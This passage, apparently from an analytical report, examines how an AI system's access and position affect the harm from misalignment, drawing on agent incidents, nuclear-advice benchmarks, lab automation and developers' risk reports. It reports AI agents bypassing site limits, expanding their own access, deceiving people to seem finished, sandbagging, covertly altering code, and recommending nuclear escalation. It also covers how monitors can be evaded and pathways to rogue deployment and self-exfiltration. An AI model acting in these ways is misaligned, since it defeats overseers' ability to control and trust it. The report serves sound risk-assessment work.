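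The site's spam filter, which somebody else had set up, stopped the tip at the last step. The site never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. If the model had not had live access, the false tip would have been a few lines in a test log. Applying least privilege on the police site would not have helped much, because a public tip form has to accept messages from strangers.

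Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Claude could still act on the same disposition wherever customers give it a browser. Anthropic also said publicly that it was modifying its training to make further misbehavior less likely, according to Fortune. The training change is the only part of the response aimed at the disposition.

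The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that agents with internet access sometimes took unauthorised actions. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, two researchers draw different lessons from such incidents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the more immediate danger is people giving capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, is struck that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes and that developers still can't prevent this despite multibillion-dollar incentives.

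I don't think these views conflict, because Mitchell is talking mainly about how much harm an incident can do, and Hobbhahn about how often incidents happen. If Hobbhahn is right that the disposition is hard to train away, operators have more reason to limit access, which they can do today.

### Misalignment, mistakes and attacks

An agent might delete a production database for different reasons. It may know that it should leave the database alone and delete it anyway to finish the task, which is misalignment. It may believe that it is working on a test copy, which is an honest mistake. Or it may follow instructions that an outsider planted in a web page, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The loss is the same in each case, and broad access makes every case worse.

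The causes can be hard to tell apart. After a preliminary investigation, Anthropic blamed two alignment failures for the hacking tests that reached real systems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow goal. Anthropic also thinks the test set-up contributed, since it included a false statement that there was no internet access and a fictional target that shared its name with a real website. A model that attacks a real company because it sincerely believes the company is fictional has made a mistake. Explaining away good evidence that the company is real is closer to misalignment, but a log of the model's actions might look identical in both cases.

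The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. The agent on the production database uses 100 workarounds a year, at an expected cost of $500,000. Suppose it also makes 300 honest mistakes a year, with the same loss per incident and the same unmitigated share, for a total expected harm of $2 million. Training that eliminated every workaround would save $500,000. A narrower credential that cut the loss per incident by 90% would save $1.8 million, because it would limit the damage from both workarounds and mistakes.

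The formula works less well for attacks. An attacker looks for the most damaging action available, so the average loss from the agent's own errors is a poor guide. Attackers also try harder when the access is worth more, so the number of attacks depends on the agent's position. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions when it reads the open web, and can act on them only if it has the tools to do so. Giving a browser to an agent that can already make payments may therefore add far more risk than giving one to an agent that can only write summaries.

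Blame can also be shared. In the email case from *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider pressured the agent, but the agent came up with the reset. An operator measuring how often a disposition causes incidents should record such cases separately, or the rate will partly reflect how many people were trying to fool the agent.

### Limiting access and what it costs

Stix and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege through a series of checks for whoever deploys an AI system. The deployer should first ask whether the task needs a given affordance. If it does, they should consider every action the affordance could enable and what might go wrong, then limit it as far as is feasible by granting only the minimum permissions the task needs. Stix and colleagues also recommend checking whether a failure could cascade through connected systems, including by having people deliberately try to cause such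 a failure.

The checks are easy to apply to the shop's agent. It needs to read orders to find out why the page is slow, but it has no reason to delete them, and a copy of the database would probably be enough for most of the work. The checks are much harder to apply to a command line or a browser, because nobody can list every action these tools allow. In practice, the deployer has to restrict which machines the tool can reach, which accounts it is logged into, and how much money it can spend.

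Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent that can't change the live page has to hand its fix to an engineer, and one that needs approval can work only as fast as someone approves its actions. Stix and colleagues ask deployers to weigh the benefits of broader permissions against the risks of reduced human oversight. They also expect that economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access will grow.

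The invented figures from the database example show that whether checking an agent's work is worth the cost depends on the agent's position. Suppose a person spends one minute checking each of the agent's 100,000 tasks a year, at $60 an hour. The checking takes about 1,700 hours and costs $100,000. If it cuts the unmitigated share from 10% to 2%, it saves $400,000 on the production database but only $800 in the test environment. A company that applied one approval rule to both would either waste money on the test environment or leave the database exposed.

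Tightening access to existing systems can also slow product development. When Anthropic hardened its systems in 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

A company that follows least privilege for every agent can still miss risks that arise from combinations of permissions. Parisel explains that agents can pass work to one another, so permissions that look harmless individually may be dangerous together. Suppose one agent writes bug reports for the engineering department, and a second agent reads those reports and can also read payroll records in finance. Neither permission is alarming by itself, but a misleading bug report could influence an agent with access to everyone's salary.

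Parisel proposes a way to find such combinations. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it and individual systems below those. It then calculates a distance between any two resources:

*Distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)*

*D* is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that contains both resources, counting the top as zero. The multiplier runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Bug reports and payroll records share only the top level, the whole company, so *D* is 0 and the base distance is 0.5. Payroll's multiplier of 1.75 raises that to 0.875. For two systems within engineering, *D* is 1 and the base distance is 0.125, so even the highest multiplier gives only 0.25. A pair within one department therefore always scores lower than a pair that spans two, however sensitive the resources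 are.

One agent counts as able to influence another if the two can message each other or the first can write something the second reads, provided that the largest relevant distance also reaches a threshold the company sets. At a threshold of 0.5, the bug-report agent is linked to the agent that reads payroll. Parisel then counts the second agent's permissions, and those of any agents further along the chain, as part of the first agent's effective autonomy.

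The method selects combinations for closer review, and Parisel illustrates it with a worked example instead of testing it on real incidents. It can't estimate the loss per incident because the distance measures how far apart two resources are in the company. Reading a record and deleting it are therefore at distance zero, although deletion may do far more harm.

Parisel also highlights agents that control others' access. An agent that approves access requests may be unable to open any confidential files itself, but it decides who can. Reviewers who listed only the files each agent can open would rate it as harmless.

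## Government advice and biology laboratories

An agent that approves access requests does harm indirectly, through what it lets other people open. A model that writes ministry briefings or plans experiments also does harm only indirectly, because an official must act on the briefing, or a scientist or robot must carry out the plan. Such a model may have no tools. The stakes depend on who relies on its text, what they do with it and who checks it first.

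In this setting, an incident in the expected-harm formula is a misleading piece of text, and the loss per incident is the harm from the decision that text would lead to. When a minister makes the decision, the unmitigated share depends on how much competing advice, time and expertise the minister can draw on.

### From a briefing to a decision

Suppose a foreign patrol boat has rammed a fishing vessel, and a minister has to recommend a response by evening. An aide asks a model to summarise the reports and list the options, then edits the result down to two pages. The model can't contact anyone or look anything up.

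If the request shows that the minister wants to send a warship, a model that tends to flatter will stress the evidence that the ramming was deliberate and play down a report of engine failure. The minister then takes the briefing as independent support for a view that the model has only repeated. This does little harm if the minister is right, but it removes a chance to discover the mistake if the minister is wrong. A second adviser who doesn't know what the minister wants can interrupt this process. So can a colleague with the opposite view who asks the same model, because it will agree with each of them and give conflicting answers.

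Overconfidence is different because it can weaken the check that would have caught it. The model might write that the ramming was "almost certainly" deliberate when the evidence supports a probability of about 60%, and the minister may then see no need to wait for the coastguard's recording. An office can detect overconfidence on routine questions by tracking the model's forecasts, but naval crises are too rare for this. For example, if the model gives 50 forecasts a probability of 90% and only 30 come true, instead of the expected 45, the office will notice.

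A model's lean towards escalation can reach the minister through the list of options alone, even if every sentence in the briefing is accurate. The model might put the warship first, describe it in the most detail and leave out a private call to the other government. An experienced diplomat would notice the missing call, but a new aide might not. The navy, the foreign ministry and an ally would all have time to comment if the minister had a week to decide, but if the decision is due by the evening, the two-page briefing may be all the minister has read.

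Rival sources of advice help only if they are independent. Suppose each of two advisers misses a skewed briefing 20% of the time. If they work independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If both check it by asking the model that wrote it, both could miss it close to 20% of the time. A government that buys the same assistant for every department may therefore have fewer rival sources than it appears to have.

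A model can influence a government's decisions even when humans make them. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). A leader who picks from a list of options that a model wrote still keeps that promise. Anthropic includes this kind of harm, the undermining of major governments' decisions, among the threats in its August risk report.

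### Transcribing archives and selecting targets

Stix and colleagues contrast transcribing military archives with selecting targets, which shows how much the stakes depend on how the output is used. They describe a high-stakes context as one where people can reasonably expect a malfunction to have severe effects, and which is complex or fast enough for a malfunction to spread before anyone can respond.

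Errors in archive work can normally be corrected later. Suppose a model that tends to fill gaps is transcribing a water-damaged page and invents a plausible map reference instead of marking it illegible. The error enters a searchable file, but the archive still has the original page, so a historian who needs the reference can check it. In military targeting, the same tendency could lead a model to invent the location of a strike. Staff might have only minutes to notice, and nobody can reverse a strike.

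Automation can reduce the number of people in a position to notice mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. Before 2026, an army corps with 20 people using the system performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Some of those 2,000 people would have caught one another's mistakes. A staff of 20 working at that speed has less chance to catch them, so the unmitigated share could rise even if the system makes fewer errors than people did.

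The archive job can also become high-stakes without any change to the model. Suppose an intelligence unit later loads the transcribed files into a database that targeting staff search. The staff would then treat the invented map reference as evidence of what stands at a site. The transcription model has the same affordances and permissions as before, but its influence has grown because of a decision made in another office. To catch this, an assessor has to trace who uses the output and reassess the stakes whenever those users change.

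Stix and colleagues argue that deployers should reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. Advice on nuclear policy is less clear-cut, and is the case where researchers have collected the most data on how models lean.

### Wargames and foreign-policy questions

The early reference point is a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design in detail. In each simulation, one language model played eight invented nations for 14 days. Every day, each nation chose from 27 types of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated the conflict over the course of a simulation. The researchers found no predictable pattern in when the models escalated. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2,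 which are now several generations old.

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could reduce the escalation. They reran the version with no initial crisis on Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the standard instructions, the average score was 6.37. When the instructions also made the model write down some de-escalation strategies before acting, the average fell by 57% to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared. Nearly eliminating the randomness in the model's output cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

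The result is good news for an operator who already knows which way a model leans, because the added instructions took fewer than 50 words. It is weaker evidence that the advice improved, because Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated nations achieved their aims. A model that always counsels restraint could be a poor adviser to a country facing invasion. Escalation still grew during the simulation, reaching an average of 6.5 on the last day with the added instructions and 11.1 without them.

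Much newer models escalate too, at least when they play the leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its chosen action more extreme. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing.

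GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If deadlines do make the model more likely to escalate, the minister with the patrol boat faces a greater risk, because a short deadline also leaves other advisers less time to object.

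The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is closer to advising than Payne's study, in which the models were trying to win a contest. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on crisis escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They gave eight models each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

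The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their escalation answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. A readiness to threaten could still matter because threats in Payne's games drew counter-escalation more often than compliance. Two governments whose advisers both tend to recommend threats might therefore provoke each other without either wanting a war.

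A model's advice on one kind of question did not reliably predict its advice on another. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model almost always advised states against seeking their own nuclear weapons. A ministry that tested a model only on crises could therefore misjudge how the model would advise a treaty negotiator.

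The nuclear share also varied by country. Across the eight models, it was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the difference may be appropriate.

The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five on some question, an official who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation, and asking five times raises the chance to 67%. Repeating a question is an easy check, but it won't expose a model that has the same bias every time. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use the most often.

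The multiple-choice format may exaggerate or hide some of the models' tendencies. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on the other subjects. In those 40 answers, the models mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and only one proposal had a nuclear element. Real advisers can also ask for more information or suggest consulting an ally, which the format did not allow.

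It is hard to say how much of this counts as misalignment, because threats are an ordinary part of deterrence, the benchmark has no correct answers, and no human experts took the same test. The best human comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models they tested were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. But those models are now old, and aggression towards an imaginary opponent is quite different from a disposition that developers and users would reject in a working adviser.

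These experiments also don't involve officials. They measure what models recommend in games and questionnaires, and Jensen and colleagues leave to future research whether these tendencies change anyone's decisions. There is therefore little direct evidence that misalignment distorts government advice. An assessor could take a rough incident rate from this work but would need other evidence for the unmitigated share.

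### How readily people follow advice

The experiment by Kahn and colleagues provides part of the missing step. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

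Kahn and colleagues separately analyzed trials where the AI was wrong and the participant could have noticed by checking the aircraft's shape. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets would follow the wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. If a ministry received ten skewed briefings a year, staff who behaved like the public would act on an average of 1.8 of them, and staff who behaved like the cadets would act on 0.8. Having staff who behaved like the cadets instead of the public would cut expected harm by more than half with no change to the model.

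Officials may not do as well, because nobody can check a claim about another government's intentions the way participants could check a wing shape against a picture. The cadets' training may explain their advantage, but Kahn and colleagues can't prove it. Scepticism also causes mistakes. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

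A good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes narrow misalignment especially risky in an adviser, because months of good briefings can lead staff to stop checking before the one subject comes up on which the model misleads them.

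Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how far a model could move opinion by itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

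Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up outside them.

AI systems can be very persuasive once people are listening. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that, across nearly 19,000 conversations, AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to writing at human speed and length.

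The participants in the covert experiment were members of the public, and it isn't obvious whether officials would be easier or harder to influence. Officials know more about their subject and have colleagues who will argue with them. But they also ask for advice on the exact question they have to decide, read the answer closely and may not have formed a view yet. A misaligned adviser would combine the audience of the open conversation with the hidden aim of the covert one, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

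Even a small effect can matter when a model has an influential position. Suppose a skewed briefing makes a minister one percentage point more likely to approve a disastrous policy that would cost $10 billion. The expected harm from that briefing is $100 million.

### Misuse and misalignment in biology

Most public concern about AI in biology is over misuse, where a person wants to cause harm and a model helps. But a misaligned model can do damage even when everyone involved means well. For example, it might invent a result when a scientist wants an honest one, or skip the safety check on an experiment.

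Excessive compliance can involve both narrow misalignment and misuse. A disposition to help with dangerous requests counts as narrow misalignment because developers would reject it, but it rarely causes serious harm without a user who has bad intentions. To separate the cases, an assessor can ask whether the harm would remain if the user meant well.

Different dispositions matter in different laboratory jobs:

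| Job | What happens to the output | Dispositions to worry about | What could interrupt the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions | A person reads it and may try it | Excessive compliance, invented facts | The person's lack of skill or equipment |
| Designing experiments | Scientists may follow the plan for weeks | Invented results, concealed doubts | Review by colleagues, repeat experiments |
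| Running equipment | Instruments act on it at once | Skipped checks, invented results | Limits built into the machines, staff on site |
| Screening orders | A supplier ships or refuses the goods | Excessive compliance, skipped checks | A second reviewer |

In the first two jobs, a person with some training usually reads the model's text before anyone acts on it in an experiment. An invented fact about a protein might send a student to the wrong shelf, while an invented result in a research plan could waste a year of a team's work and influence other laboratories that rely on the team's paper. The laboratory agent that got around a biosafety hold has the third job, where a bad choice may expose a technician before anyone has time to read a log.

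### Text without laboratory skill

The largest trial of the question-answering job supports the idea that a lack of skill is a barrier. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled a virology project. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time without the usual safety filters.

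Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference could be due to chance. AI users also got further through the work, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

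The trial can't rule out a meaningful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models tested date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones.

Hands-on skill seems to have been a large part of the problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. AI seems to help novices much more with work at a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

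Hong and colleagues measured how much models helped users, so their trial provides little evidence of how often models are misaligned, but it does show what happens to bad advice in a laboratory. The models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to spot these errors. The experiments then failed. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to believe less strongly that the models were helping them. Failed experiments are a check on bad advice that a minister doesn't have, because a country can't try a policy several times in a week and keep the version that works. But this check catches only mistakes that make an experiment fail, so an invented safety margin could go unnoticed until somebody gets hurt.

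### Laboratories that run themselves

If novices fail mainly because they lack manual skill, a robot removes part of the barrier. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their estimate to AI systems that connect to automated laboratory equipment.

Such laboratories already exist. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on robots and AI that run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks has built an autonomous laboratory where robots replace the benches (Riddle, *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*, 2026). A February 2026 preprint, cited in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), describes using a GPT-5-driven laboratory to make protein production cheaper and more productive.

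These systems are less general than the word "autonomous" suggests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, concludes that language models with tools can close parts of the cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing, within a bounded apparatus. A laboratory may be well integrated but able to perform only a few physical operations. An agent running such a laboratory can misuse only the operations its machines support, so its possible effects are much easier to list than those of an agent with a web browser.

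An automated laboratory often chooses each experiment based on the last one, so an invented result early on can affect every later experiment. If a model invents a result in 1% of rounds, a project with 20 rounds has about an 18% chance of containing at least one invented result.

The model may also write the records that people would use to detect its misbehavior. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's co-founder, told Riddle that the "really wild moment" was first seeing a laboratory notebook entry written by the model. A misaligned model could write false entries, so a laboratory should also save the raw instrument readings somewhere the model can't change them. A scientist can then compare a sample of entries with the readings.

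Errors in automated science can last a long time even without misalignment. The A-Lab, a materials laboratory, combined robots with machine learning to make new inorganic compounds. In January 2026 its researchers published a correction that revised their claims about how novel the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats the A-Lab as evidence that these parts can work together, and doesn't rely on its count of new materials.

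There is even less evidence of misalignment in biology laboratories than in government advice. Hong and colleagues studied human performance, and the work on automated laboratories mainly concerns what the systems can do. Neither measures how often models invent results or skip checks while running experiments. An operator would have to measure this, for example by planting samples with known answers and seeing whether the model reports them honestly.

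### Screening orders

A model can hold a high-stakes position in biology outside the laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request, and a model might do some of that screening. The model would only output a decision to approve or refuse an order, and the company's systems would carry it out.

Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, five of them from people who intend harm, and a proper check would catch all five. One model skips the check on a random 1% of orders. It approves 1,000 orders a year unchecked, but on average only 0.05 of them are dangerous, or one every 20 years.

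A second model checks every order, but when a customer argues with a refusal, it reverses the refusal half the time. If 100 customers a year argue, including all five who intend harm, it reverses 50 refusals. That is 0.05% of all orders, a twentieth of the first model's rate. But it lets through an average of 2.5 dangerous orders a year, 50 times as many as the first model, because everyone who intends harm argues.

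For an agent running equipment for trusted scientists, the order would probably reverse. Giving in to a colleague who argues would usually do little harm, while skipping 1% of safety checks could injure someone. The screening company can also fix its problem easily by sending every disputed refusal to a human reviewer, who would have about two cases a week.

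## Models that help build and test other models

AI developers use their current models to write code, produce training data and test the next model, so a flaw in one model's work can reach its successors and affect every job customers give them. Developers can't always undo these effects as easily as a DNA company can stop bad approvals by replacing a poor screening model.

### How a flaw reaches later models

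A flaw in one model can pass to another most directly through training data. Suppose a model grades a new model's practice answers, and training makes highly graded behaviour more common. If the grader gives full marks to answers that got around a restriction, the new model will learn to get around restrictions. When a model repeats in real use a behaviour that its training rewarded, Anthropic calls it *direct misalignment*. For example, a model may learn to pass software tests by writing the expected answers into the program, then do the same for customers. In *emergent misalignment*, training rewards one kind of misbehaviour, possibly a fairly harmless one, and the model goes on to misbehave in different and possibly more dangerous ways.

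Faulty rewards sometimes get past a developer's checks. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic searched the practice tasks for ways to earn a reward without doing the work. It fixed many problems but missed others, so the model trained on some faulty tasks. During training, the model sometimes expanded its own access when something blocked it, which Anthropic saw as similar to concerning behaviour after deployment.

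Errors in safety research cause harm less directly. If a model analyses an experiment on how often a monitor catches misbehaviour and overstates the catch rate, the company may trust that monitor with every model it builds afterwards. The analysing model never takes a dangerous action itself, but its error raises the share of misbehaviour that goes unmitigated across all the models the monitor covers. Similarly, a mistake in the software that filters training data affects each new model until somebody finds it.

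On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations of such behaviour. Leading models, acting as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often its own agents would do this at work.

Many errors in training data will have little lasting effect, because developers mix data from many sources and one grader's random mistakes tend to cancel out. A model's disposition is more dangerous because it biases the data in the same direction every time.

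### A small lack of effort

Suppose a model that writes meeting summaries for a company puts in 10% less effort than it could. If this makes 100 summaries, each normally worth $100, 10% less useful, the company loses $1,000. People who attended the meetings can point out what is missing.

At an AI developer, the same model writes 100 test scenarios to find out whether a new model has a dangerous flaw. With full effort, each scenario has an independent 3% chance of exposing the flaw if it exists, so the set misses it 4.8% of the time. With 10% less effort, each scenario's chance falls to 2.7%, and the set misses the flaw 6.5% of the time. If one new model in ten has such a flaw, and a missed flaw costs users $1 billion, the reduced effort adds about $1.7 million to the expected harm from each new model, which is about 1,700 times the loss in the office.

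The missing effort is also harder to notice in testing, because finding no flaws could mean either that the new model is sound or that the tests are weak. The developer could check the tests by planting known flaws in a practice model and counting how many they find.

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately performs below its ability. Mowshowitz thinks a developer would probably catch this over time, but is less confident about poor work caused by a lack of motivation. Such work already exists to some extent, though Mowshowitz doubts that the effect is large enough yet to be a serious problem by itself.

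### Anthropic's threat model

Anthropic assessed the danger from models in this kind of position in February, April and August 2026. It considered a model with "powerful affordances within an organization" that uses them to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, which raises the risk of serious harm later. A more powerful successor might cause that harm.

The likelihood of such an impact depends heavily on the model's position. Anthropic would consider it very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely. In February it called the impact "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do.

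In April, Anthropic examined six pathways to harm, which in general terms are:

1. doing poor work across safety research as a whole
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. leaving hidden weaknesses in code that could help future misaligned models
4. corrupting the training data of future models
5. copying itself out of the company's control and operating independently
6. running inside the company for a long time without authorisation.

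The August list had two more pathways, undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions within major governments, both of which had been on the February list. In April, Anthropic left out pathways based on outside use because only a small set of customers had access to Mythos Preview. The list therefore changed with who could use the model, regardless of the model's dispositions.

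Anthropic knows less about what its models do in other organisations than in its own. In August, it argued that outside use was less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm. But it judged that harm from outside use was only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, while most harm from internal use was "likely" to be.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of the risk rose over the year:

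| Assessment | Main models | Pathways | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | 8 | Low |

In February, Anthropic did not believe that Opus 4.6 consistently pursued dangerous goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. The company also cited its own monitoring and security, and the model's limited ability to carry out long software tasks.

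The April rating was higher because Mythos Preview was more capable and more autonomous. Anthropic had improved its monitoring and alignment tests, but while developing the model it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors were a significant danger with this model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

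Anthropic also acknowledged in April that it could not rule out any of the six pathways based only on limits to what Mythos Preview could do. The model worked on research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the pathways.

This is a problem for the principle of least privilege. An online shop's coding agent can speed up a page without the power to delete orders, but a model that writes training code for an AI developer can do harm with only the access that task requires. The April rating therefore depended on two other judgements, which Anthropic made separately: how likely the model was to attempt something harmful, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security.

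The August rating was higher because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three of the four break-ins from its hacking tests. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's individual claims supported a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer surprised by incidents has good reason to trust its own arguments less. The August definition was narrower than February's, so a broader definition can't explain the rise.

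Model 2 is an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic used it heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. A regulator that assessed only released products would never examine Model 2, even though the model's work could affect later products.

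Models also gain influence as they take over more of the research. Anthropic covers this in a separate chapter on automated research and development, and has set a threshold as an early warning. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

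### Inside four AI developers

The best outside evidence on models in this position comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly AI was progressing.

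METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* covers the harmful actions the agents could take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

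*Motive* covers whether agents might try. METR collected real incidents and rated how far each agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it did to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

An agent that only wants to look successful can do serious damage in safety research, even if it has no plan to weaken the company's defences. If it can't get a difficult experiment to work and reports a good result anyway, the company may rely on an ineffective safeguard.

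*Opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. The most advanced models still reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, which gave monitors useful evidence. Real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent weeks testing Anthropic's monitors from the inside could defeat them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time, which needed to reason in writing.

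METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The evidence dates from February and March, and Anthropic has since started using Mythos 5 and Model 2 internally.

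METR assessed only whether agents might intentionally cause harm within an AI company, according to its announcement in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. That excludes honest mistakes and harm the same models might do while working for customers or governments. The main conclusion is even narrower, and although it fits Anthropic's sixth pathway well, it is much less useful for judging whether a model's safety research is any good.

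The companies also had some control over the process. They couldn't veto the report, but each could leave until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have disclosed the departure. METR admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

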